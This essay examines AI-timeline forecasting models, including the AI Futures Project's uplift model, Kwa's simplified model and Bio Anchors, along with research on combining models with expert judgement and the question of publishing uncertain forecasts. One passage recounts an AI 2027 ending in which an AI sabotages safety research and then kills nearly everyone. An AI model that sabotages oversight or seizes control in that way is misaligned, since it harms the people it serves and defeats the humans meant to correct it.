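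In August the AI Futures Project conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight.

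The group also published a simple uplift model with three parameters. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady pace:

t = T × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is uplift now, U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5 months. His numbers require log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings and a wait of 21 months, which ends in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

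| Inputs | Wait |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Uplift of 32 needed, as in the full model | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift of 4 now | 13 months |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | 44 months |

The target matters much less here than it did with time horizons, as the group intended, but the starting point is now uncertain. The figure of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April, and 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downwards. Measured as uplift minus 1, those figures differ by a factor of 75, or more than six doublings. This supports the larger model's builder who told Kwa that uplift measurements might not narrow the forecast much.

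The doubling time is also based on little evidence. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median from 30 heavy users of its coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the change in method could explain part of the rise. Kokotajlo chose a slower pace than the surveys implied, partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's intuitions.

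All three methods gave similar dates. The agreement struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and made him somewhat more confident. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because after each method sets the effective compute required, the same model of growth in computing power, staff and software determines when a company reaches it. The group also admits that its existing views may have unconsciously biased its choice of inputs, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

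Even the revenue method included a large adjustment. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 24 November 2026.

### What the agreement between the models shows

The medians from these rebuilt models are close together compared with the earlier jump of up to five years:

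| Model | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Three-parameter uplift model, Kokotajlo's inputs, August 2026 | Automated coder | May 2028 |

The milestones differ, and different people chose the inputs. Kokotajlo's May 2028 date is best compared with his own mid-2028 median from the April update. In that comparison, removing about 30 parameters left the date almost unchanged. Kwa also found the larger model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification.

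That robustness extends only to the factors that were removed. METR describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and Kwa says that none of its components was new. Both models have the same kind of feedback loop and the same S-shaped rise in automation. After 2030, Kwa's projection of computing power approximates the larger model's, and he got his parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking around. If a shared assumption is wrong, both forecast dates will be wrong.

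The rebuilds do support a narrower conclusion about which factors to include. Kwa kept diminishing returns to research and the need for computing power, two of the factors that had moved the larger model's date by years. He removed research taste and the details of how tasks substitute for each other, and his date stayed in the same range. Even if the larger model's own date is no better, the model was useful because it gave Kwa a list of factors to consider removing.

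Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their medians in April were two years apart. Lifland's guess, published by the AI Futures Project, is that the biggest difference apart from the explicit inputs is their intuition about progress in coding agents, which makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo but too early to Lifland. In the discussion under the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that their forecasts were not converging even as the predicted dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

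Kwa's model and the larger one both omit several factors. Neither represents the supply of training data separately. Both treat growth in computing power as an input, so AI cannot speed up the design or production of chips in either model. Unlike Epoch AI's GATE, neither includes the effects of a growing economy on AI progress. Neither predicts whether governments or companies will slow development. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August, when it made its forecasts explicitly conditional on progress going as fast as technology allows. Comparing the two models cannot show how much any of these omissions matters, because their dates would agree just as closely even if a missing factor made a difference of ten years.

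Testing the models on past data would be better evidence, but Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible for his model, because its main effect is AI automating AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. Unlike the AI 2027 model, his behaves sensibly when run backwards, because f falls towards zero and the labour multiplier towards 1. However, a model with almost any growth rate for automation would pass that test, so passing it is little evidence for the forecast.

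METR's November study of Anthropic offers a first rough check. If AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is a cautious reading of METR's estimate, Kwa's equation implies that AI was doing about 87% of the research tasks with α at 0.2, or 69% with α at 0.35, the top of his range. He had assumed 25% to 50% at the start of the year. Either automation has advanced quickly, or labour matters more than he assumed, or scores on Anthropic's index overstate the real gain. The first two explanations would bring his date forward, but one disputed estimate from one company is not enough to tell which is right.

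## Combining a model with expert judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland put different numbers into the same equations, so their forecasts already mix a model with judgement. Judgement can enter a forecast at five points:

- Forecasters choose the model. The AI Futures Project prefers extrapolating METR's time horizon to comparing computers with the brain.
- They set its parameters, such as the time horizon an automated coder would need.
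- They adjust its output, as Lifland does when he moves the date later to allow for what the model leaves out.
- They average its output with a forecast they made without it.
- They weight several models by how much they trust each one.

Someone who uses judgement at more than one of these points may count the same opinion twice. Most of the research covers adjusting and averaging, and it comes from business, economics and epidemics, where forecasters soon learn the outcome.

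### Averaging people and models

A well-known argument for averaging comes from retail. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared managers' forecasts with simple statistical models in five business settings. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* describes the task as predicting demand for fashion sold by catalogue. In all five settings of the 1990 study, combining manager and model worked better than using either alone. The share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher than for the better of the two, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also examined a rule of thumb that weights the manager and the model equally.

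This result is compatible with the long record of formulas beating human judges. An expert who is less accurate than a formula can still improve it by making different mistakes. Suppose that neither forecast is biased, that their typical misses are a and b years, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The typical miss of their average is then

½ × √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

| Model's miss (years) | Expert's miss (years) | Correlation of errors | Average's miss (years) |
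|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

In the third row, the expert is much worse than the model but still reduces the error slightly, while in the last row the same expert increases it. People who forecast AI timelines mostly read the same METR chart and arguments that the modellers use, so their errors are probably closely correlated with the model's.

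McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, combined people's forecasts of COVID-19 with those of 46 computational models. Across six monthly surveys in the first half of 2021, 391 members of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, predicted weekly cases and deaths in the United States two or three weeks ahead. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models on average, but the crowd's combined forecast was about as accurate as the models'. Adding the crowd to the models improved the forecasts of cases but not those of deaths.

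The improvement is tentative because the study, which McAndrew and colleagues call exploratory, covered only 12 outcomes, six for cases and six for deaths. People also skipped far more forecasts than the models did (71% compared with 34%), so the researchers tried ten ways of filling the gaps. The best of these gave a statistically significant improvement for cases, but with ten attempts, one could succeed by chance. The simplest version, which filled no gaps and weighted all forecasts equally, also did better than the models alone, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.14). Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy gave no consistent benefit over equal weights.

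In all six surveys, the crowd's and the models' central forecasts of cases were wrong in the same direction. The average of two such forecasts lies between them, so it cannot be closer to the truth than the better one. Averaging still keeps a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which forecast will be better from relying entirely on the worse one.

McAndrew and colleagues recommend asking people about cases and feeding the answers into a model of deaths. *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024) similarly used human forecasts of an influenza epidemic as data for a model. The model predicted the timing and height of the peak better than the human forecasts alone. It also made better long-term forecasts than a control model trained only on surveillance data.

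The Hodgkin's disease study also suggests that experts forecasting AI may be more useful for estimating a model's inputs, such as how much AI speeds up programmers today, than for predicting the date of full automation.

### Which adjustments helped

Companies often give managers a statistical forecast and let them change it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand from four companies, along with the outcomes. In three of the companies, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

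*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, covers makers of drugs, food and household products, which forecast monthly, and a retailer, which forecast weekly. Software forecast sales from past sales. Staff from marketing, sales and production then met to discuss promotions, the weather and other news, and agreed on a final number. They changed about a fifth of the forecasts. The table shows the median percentage error on the changed forecasts, and how often staff moved the forecast in the right direction. A change counts as small if it was below the median size for its group.

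| Change | Error before | Error after | Small changes in right direction | Large changes in right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

Even for the manufacturers, raising forecasts increased the average error from 29% to 40%, because some of the increases were far too large, though the median error fell. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to optimism about sales. The retailer's staff also often confused how much customers would buy with how much the shop should stock, which partly explains its figures.

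Large changes probably did better because managers made them only when they had solid information, such as a planned promotion. Making a weakly supported change larger would not make it more accurate. Banning small changes could also make forecasts worse. When the researchers cancelled the smallest half of the changes in later data, the manufacturers' average error rose for both increases and reductions, partly because many of the small reductions had been in the right direction but should have been larger.

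The researchers also tried averaging each final number with the software's forecast. This halved every change the managers had made, but it didn't combine two independent opinions, because the managers had already seen the software's forecast. For the manufacturers, halving the increases reduced the average error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but halving the reductions raised it from 29.8% to 49.3%. Shrinking every change by a fixed proportion therefore helps when people overreact, but it makes forecasts worse if they already react too little.

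Weak software may have made the managers look better than they were. At the retailer, a forecast that sales would stay the same was more accurate than the software's forecast or the final one. But economists' adjustments to more elaborate models have also done fairly well. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compares economists' adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same macroeconomic models and finds that adjusting improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

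These studies give some support to adjusting a timeline model for a specific, well-understood omission. They are less helpful for judging whether adjustments towards earlier or later dates deserve more trust. Lowering a sales forecast usually meant accepting bad news, but an early date for powerful AI may be good news to an investor and bad news to someone worried about safety. Each forecaster would have to ask which date would be more convenient for them, and be more suspicious of adjustments towards it.

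### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a forecaster should sometimes overrule a formula, and his example was a man with a broken leg. Suppose a formula uses a man's habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A forecaster who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's data to show their effect on cinema visits, but the effect is obvious.

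But almost every case has some unusual feature, and few of these matter as much as a broken leg. Imagine 100 evenings on which the formula predicts a visit, and the man goes on 90 of them. He has a broken leg on 2 of the other 10. An observer who overrules the formula only on those two evenings is right 92 times. Now suppose the observer also overrules it on 10 ordinary evenings because the man seems tired or it looks like rain, and these things make no difference. He still goes out on about 9 of those 10 evenings. Compared with the formula, the observer gains three correct predictions and loses nine, and so is right 84 times instead of 90.

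Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed statistical forecasts despite having no extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept doing it even though a display showed that the changes were making their forecasts less accurate and losing them money. When people had reliable information about a special event, their changes usually improved the forecasts.

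For AI timelines, an enforced ban on large training runs would be a broken-leg case, because the past data contain nothing like it and it would obviously delay AI. A bug in the forecasting model's code is another good reason to overrule the output, especially if the modeller can calculate how far the bug moved the date. An impressive new AI model is usually a poor reason, because METR's trend line is already fitted to results from models that impressed people when they came out. The new result belongs in the data, where it might change the estimated doubling time.

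Kokotajlo's intuition in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. He felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away, and pointed to the progress of the previous five years and the progress in coding over the previous year. Much of that progress was already in the trend his model extended. His intuition may also have reflected something else he had noticed about AI, but the reason he gave was not a broken leg.

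### How AI forecasters adjust their own models

Lifland moved the date from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and for training data. The model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would make the date a little later, at least if AI companies cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

Lifland also used his judgement to shorten part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project forecasts how long AI will take to get from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Lifland raised the chance that this takes less than three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip production and the wider economy, which could speed up the later stages. He thought allowing for unknown mistakes would probably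 mean a slower transition, but he considered the reasons for a faster one stronger.

Lifland also made the forecast more uncertain. The model gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by 2062, and he moved that date to 2085. Allowing for unknown mistakes should usually widen a forecast like this, because those mistakes could have made the date either too early or too late.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no human-level AI in 2050. His intuition and some private information favoured an earlier date. But he also wanted to be cautious, which for him meant a later date, and he thought the recent fast growth might fade as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning.

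Kokotajlo expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier within about three months, once he had more information. But a forecaster who expects new information to make the date earlier should move it immediately, by at least the average change expected. By April, his median was more than a year earlier, although much of that shift came from new data on the pace of progress.

Lifland's adjustments have a mixed record by his own later judgement. He came to prefer his adjusted date of 2030 to the AI 2027 model's December 2028. But his April 2026 median of mid-2030 was slightly earlier than the newer model's unadjusted date, so by that estimate his second adjustment moved the date in the wrong direction. Two cases are too few to show whether his adjustments help.

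### Weighting several models

Epoch AI's review of forecasts from around the end of 2022 combined models instead of adjusting one. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five models was to be essentially right, and the institute averaged their answers:

| Model | Average weight | Lowest and highest | Human-level AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
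| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Insights | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

The phase transitions model uses the number of times the economy doubled between earlier transformations, such as the industrial revolution. The insights model combines a guess at what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made with the assumption that the rest will come at a steady rate.

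The combined models gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. Epoch AI warned readers that such results depend heavily on the weights. Applying each staff member's weights separately to the probabilities in the table gives chances ranging from 16% to 41% by 2050. These eight people worked at the same institute and looked at the same five models, so a wider group might have disagreed more.

The weights also had to add up to 1, so none was left for the possibility that all five models were badly wrong. In Bio Anchors, Cotra had assigned 10% to "none of these" to allow for this. Without such an option, a model can receive a large weight merely because the others look worse.

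Epoch AI combined the judgement-based forecasts separately from the models. It gave Samotsvety's forecast the largest weight, 0.40, and got a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045. Keeping the two groups apart was sensible because Cotra's personal forecast was an update of Bio Anchors. Averaging the models' 27% with the 57% would have counted Bio Anchors twice, once as a model and once through her forecast.

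### Counting the same judgement twice

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a milestone arrives by a certain date, and an expert who has not seen the model says 20%. The simple average is 30%. Another method averages the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model's odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, and the expert's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

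√(0.667 × 0.25) = 0.408

Odds of 0.408 correspond to a probability of 0.408/1.408, or about 29%.

The choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters a lot when one probability is extreme. If the expert had said 1%, the simple average would be 20.5% and the geometric method would give 7.6%. Epoch AI used the simple average for models because each one rests on different assumptions. If there is a 50% chance that a model's assumptions are right, its forecast should get half the weight. Epoch AI used the geometric method for expert forecasts because each expert has already tried to take everything into account.

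Both methods go wrong if the model's 40% is not independent of the expert's 20%. Say the expert builds the model, thinks 40% looks too high, and chooses more cautious parameters until the model gives 30%. Averaging that with the original 20% gives 25%. The calculation looks like an equal split, but the expert's intuition now has three-quarters of the weight:

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

If an expert whose own estimate is 20% keeps adjusting the model until it also gives 20%, the average is 20% and the model has contributed nothing. The expert may even become more confident, because two methods now seem to agree. It therefore matters whether AI 2027 fitted its parameters to intuition, as a critic suspected and Lifland partly conceded.

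The model's forecast can also be counted twice. An expert who has seen the model's 40% may drift from 20% to 30% without noticing, and averaging the two forecasts then gives 35% instead of 30%. The managers in the supply-chain study had the same problem, since they knew the software's forecast before they gave their own.

A third risk is that an adjustment counts the same consideration twice. A modeller who worries about a shortage of training data might choose a longer doubling time to be safe, then move the resulting date later because the model has no term for data. Fildes and colleagues give a similar warning about the four companies they studied. None estimated the effect of each piece of news separately, which made it easy to count something twice or forget it. Three had software with space for notes, but staff used it too haphazardly to be able to explain their past changes from the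 notes.

### A procedure that keeps them apart

A forecaster can avoid most of this by doing things in a fixed order:

1. Write down an intuitive forecast, with the main reasons for it, before running the model.
2. Set each parameter using evidence about that parameter, without looking at the date it implies.
3. List the factors the model omits. Give each one a direction and a size, and include an allowance for unknown mistakes.
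4. Adjust the model's date once, using either the list or the intuitive forecast.
5. Keep the model's original date, the intuitive date and the final one, and score all three later.

Lifland has tried something like the second step. In the AXRP interview, he says that to set the parameter for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps would be for AI, such as from 1-minute to 5-minute tasks or from 100-year to 500-year tasks. He did this without knowing what his answers implied for the parameter, then chose the value that best fitted them, also giving some weight to how well the model reproduced past data. The value still depends on his judgement, but a judgement about task difficulty is less likely to repeat his opinion about the date.

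The doubling time already reflects the past effect of some factors, such as investment. In the third step, such a factor belongs on the list only if the forecaster expects its growth to change.

In the fourth step, using both the list and the intuitive forecast may count the same concern twice. Suppose the model gives January 2031 and the intuitive forecast is January 2035, mainly because the forecaster expects a shortage of data. The list adds a year for data and a year for unknown mistakes, and subtracts six months because AI may speed up chip design, so the adjusted date is July 2032. Averaging the original model date with the intuitive forecast gives January 2033. Either date is reasonable, but averaging the adjusted date with the intuitive forecast gives October 2033, which counts the data shortage twice. The list is the better choice when the forecaster can explain most of the disagreement.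 The average makes more sense when the forecaster has a good record but cannot say exactly what the model is missing.

A strict ban on changing parameters after seeing the date would do harm, because people often find bugs by noticing a strange result. The forecaster should make a correction only if they would also have made it had it moved the date the other way, and should keep a record of the earlier result. The first step also can't guarantee independence, because anyone who follows AI closely has already seen other people's models, so it helps to ask a colleague who has not seen this one.

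Scoring experts' adjustments to a model's forecasts is slow if the only question is when AI will automate coding. Forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within months, such as METR's next time horizon or an AI company's revenue, and count how often their adjusted forecast is closer to the outcome than the model's. If the questions came from different periods and each adjustment were as likely to hurt as to help, at least 15 out of 20 adjustments would help only about 2% of the time.

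## Whether to publish an imperfect forecast

A forecaster with a flawed model and an adjusted date still has to decide who should see them. The AI Futures Project published almost everything behind AI 2027, including a month-by-month story, five research supplements and the code. Cotra released Bio Anchors as a draft. Yudkowsky argued about timelines for years but avoided naming dates. These three cases provide most of the evidence on publishing AI timelines, and much of that evidence comes from the forecasters themselves or their critics.

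### How readers took AI 2027

According to project figures quoted by titotal, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched one of the interviews about it. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and a YouTube video about the scenario later drew millions of views. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

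The authors set the story in 2027 because they considered it one of the most likely years, but none of them thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 26%, and the median is the end of 2029.

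AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, corrects mistakes in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some exaggerated the change in its forecasts by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 gives about three and a half.

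Several articles also presented the default date on the group's new website as Kokotajlo's forecast. The date came from Lifland's inputs, as a note beside the graphs said. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

This is good evidence for the first part of titotal's complaint, that readers drop the caveats. There is much less evidence for the second part, that people base life decisions on the forecast. titotal reports seeing this happen but describes no cases. A writer who replied to titotal looked for examples and discusses people saving less for a few years or delaying having children, but considers these reasonable precautions. Nobody in the exchange shows how common such decisions are or whether AI 2027 caused them.

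The benefits are just as uncertain. Lifland thinks the title made people focus on the date more than the team expected, but that many of them rightly came to take an early arrival more seriously. He also thinks that people who enter AI safety through AI 2027 probably understand the danger more clearly than those who enter it in other ways. These are his impressions, and he has an obvious interest in concluding that the forecast did good.

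### When a model looks more reliable than it is

titotal also objects that the supplements made the story look more rigorous than it was. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, for example, but some of those reviewers had seen only parts of it. A casual reader who sees so much data and so many graphs may assume that the dates follow from them, when many of the inputs were guesses.

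Critics said something similar about Bio Anchors. Open Philanthropy called the report informal, but Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors* that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. The critic who estimated the number of car dealerships goes further, saying the report probably made policy worse among effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

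The critic asserts this without naming a decision that the report changed. Bio Anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, which could have justified preparing early. Cotra also moved her own median to 2040 within two years. Testing the claim would require knowing what Open Philanthropy would have funded without the report.

Samuelson's economics textbook contains a better-documented example of a published model that misled readers. In the 1961 edition, he wrote that the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one but growing faster. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), he expected it to overtake the American economy between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012.

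The forecast is simple enough to check. An economy half the size of another catches up in

t = ln 2 / (difference in annual growth rates)

According to Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006), the graph in the 1961 edition starts in 1960. To overtake the American economy in 1984, the Soviet economy would have had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster. To overtake it in 1997, the difference would have had to be about 1.9 points. At those rates, the Soviet economy would have been 73% to 89% as large as the American one by 1980. But Levy and Peart (2011) found in *Soviet growth and American textbooks* that American textbooks kept the ratio between the two economies constant from 1960 to 1980, yet still described the Soviet economy as growing faster.

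Samuelson was not the only economist who was too optimistic about the Soviet economy. According to Consulting by RPM's *Samuelson Et Al. Goofed on Soviet Union Because of Their Models* (2010), Campbell McConnell's textbook put Soviet output at half of America's in 1963 and still did so in 1990. Levy and Peart trace part of the optimism to assuming that the Soviet economy was efficient and neglecting its institutions. In this case, leaving out a factor made the forecast much worse. The economist Brad DeLong has nevertheless defended the forecasts as a reasonable use of the standard growth model, which calculates output from capital, labour and how well an economy uses them. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* disputes his defence point by point.

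JWS cited Samuelson's forecast to show that a formal model can be worse than none. Publishing the forecast is easier to defend than how Samuelson handled it afterwards. Marginal Revolution reports that later editions of his textbook did not acknowledge that the earlier predicted dates had been wrong. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, Levy and Peart describe overconfidence and "an asymmetric response to past forecast errors". A private forecaster could have done the same thing, and outsiders would have had no editions to compare.

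Publication can still do harm before anyone finds the mistake. JWS's other example is the 2010 economics paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which JWS remembers being used to justify austerity across Europe. Critics later found that its spreadsheet had averaged only 15 of about 20 countries. AI 2027's website had likewise attracted most of those million visitors before titotal's critique appeared in June 2025, and the authors did not add their note about the bug in the research-automation equation until December.

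### Questions with no useful number

One commenter in the discussion of Bio Anchors had faced this choice at work in 2015, while writing a report on how large the market for carbon-fibre composites in cars would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by more than three orders of magnitude, the difference between a market of $10 million and one of more than $10 billion. The commenter persuaded the company that no estimate would help anyone make a decision, and explained this in the report's introduction. The rest of the report was mostly a flowchart of how the market might develop and what to do in each case.

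The commenter thinks that Bio Anchors could have been useful as a private exercise, but that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. However, the commenter did not want every flawed forecast kept private, and was impressed by AI 2027 because its authors had been very open about the limits of their method and had worked hard to correct misunderstandings.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) gives a different reason for avoiding numbers. He calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. But he admits that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050.

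Readers then estimated Yudkowsky's median for themselves, and one concluded that it must be 2045 at the latest and more likely 2040. Alexander noted that Yudkowsky had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. A well-known forecaster who withholds a date may therefore only leave people with a less accurate idea of the forecast.

The carbon-fibre rule depends on whether the range is too wide for the decision at hand. Suppose that preparing for early AI costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million in losses if AI does arrive early. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of early arrival is above 5%, so a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 40% should both prepare. If preparing cost $6 million, the threshold would be 30%, and only the second forecaster should prepare.

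Lifland made a related point in his reply to titotal. His revised 2025 model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Moving the median by a year or two would not change a decision with a 5% threshold, but it could change a very expensive one. Another commenter argued that AI 2027 fell far short of justifying a large shift of the world's resources, or of charitable money, towards preparing for 2027.

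### Harm from a forecast that is right

Some objections to publishing would apply even to a perfect model. Yudkowsky worried that thinking about timelines could harm people's mental health, including his own, and thought others might cope less well than he did. He also wrote that he would not draw attention to an AI technique he thought was promising, because he did not want AI to arrive sooner. A forecaster who explains in detail why AI will come early might similarly give developers ideas. This risk is small for a model built on METR's public chart, but greater if the forecaster knows an AI company's unpublished research.

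A commenter on titotal's critique feared that short timelines would encourage a race between the United States and China. The commenter expected AI 2027 to support people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued that America must stay ahead of China in AI. They thought this could worsen relations and raise the risk of war, which they considered more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover.

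The argument is plausible, since a government that expects a decisive technology within two years has less time to negotiate and more reason to hurry. But the commenter names no government decision that the forecast influenced. The scenario is also a warning against such a race. In one of its two endings, the leading American project keeps racing China despite signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. Readers could still remember the early date and miss the warning, just as journalists reported the date without the caveats.

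### What people rely on when nobody publishes

titotal's advice is to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would do serious damage if the forecast were wrong. titotal declined to offer another model, because precise yearly forecasts would only make people more overconfident.

The writer who looked for examples of life decisions replied that doing nothing is also a bet. People who ignore AI 2027 still act on some view of the future, often the unstated assumption that staying in their current job is a good idea. The writer thought far more people were underreacting to AI than overreacting, and that most of the decisions people had reportedly made would do them little harm if AI took longer. For instance, a student who leaves university to work on AI safety can probably recover if AI comes late.

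The writer also doubted that people who work on AI policy could make plans that suit every timeline. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing a little of both could work badly on either timeline. The writer accepted that a false alarm might damage policy advocates' credibility, and that this could do more harm than acting too late. It is unknown which would be worse, so this reply establishes that inaction does harm but not that it does more harm than a false alarm.

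Another commenter mostly agreed with titotal's advice but pointed out that to follow it, people need at least a vague idea of how likely each future is. Nobody can prepare equally for everything, and an action that works if AI arrives in 2028 or 2045 may fail if it arrives in 2090.

Alexander makes a related argument on Astral Codex Ten, that an uncertain forecast can be wrong in either direction, so AI could arrive much earlier than Bio Anchors suggests. He says that many critics noticed the model's uncertainty and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. He treats such forecasts as small pieces of evidence that are worth having because there is so little other evidence.

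Yudkowsky would add that the two directions need not be equally likely. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, so estimates of the computation needed that assume today's methods will probably be too high. This strengthens Alexander's warning for compute-based models. But it doesn't show that publishing a specific date helps, because people could take early arrival seriously without one.

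### What others corrected

Publishing helped people find mistakes. titotal and the Reddit user who changed the starting horizon needed the details of AI 2027's model, and Crox needed Davidson's growth rates. Some other mistakes, such as the faulty argument about release dates, were visible without the code.

Public code does not guarantee that anyone will check it properly. The writer who defended acting on AI 2027 had experimented with its simulation and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. But the writer missed several problems that titotal later found. titotal wrote a critique almost as long as the write-up it examined, working in spare time and partly out of frustration at how widely the forecast was spreading. A less famous model might not have received this scrutiny.

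There is less evidence that publication led others to build something better, though Davidson did extend Cotra's model and Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model. Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how little good work had followed from AI 2027, given the attention it received. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, but he found them less exciting than the team had hoped.

The corrections improved the model's equations, but no one will know whether they made the forecast more accurate until the predicted milestone arrives. Lifland's median for human-level AI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from its replacement. In April 2026 he moved his forecast for the automated coder earlier, after AI had progressed faster than he expected.

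### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters might leave out caveats for fear that readers will dismiss a forecast that includes them. Lifland considered adding a prominent disclaimer that the AI 2027 timelines depended on many judgements as well as measured trends. He hesitated because people unfamiliar with this kind of forecasting might conclude that it was useless, though he admitted that he might have been rationalising his earlier decision to omit the disclaimer.

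Experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the numbers were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range.

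A forecaster who writes "10% by 2028 and 50% by 2034" therefore probably loses less trust than one who writes that the date is highly uncertain. But the experiments concerned facts about the present, and readers might react differently to a forecast with a range of several decades. The experiments also measured trust, not whether readers remembered the range. The journalists who misreported the uncertainty in AI 2027 trusted it enough to write about it.

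### Options between silence and a single date

A forecaster can publish something other than a single date. Each option deals with some of the objections and leaves others:

| Option | Objection it reduces | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities or a range, with no headline year | Readers fix on one date | The whole range may be in the wrong place |
| Several models, including slow ones | One curve looks established | Someone has to choose the models and weights |
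| Conditional scenarios | No single number is useful | Readers may take a vivid story for a prediction |
| Limited circulation | Press errors and a possible race | Few people can check the work |
| Code with adjustable inputs | Assumptions are hard to see | Readers take the default for the forecast |

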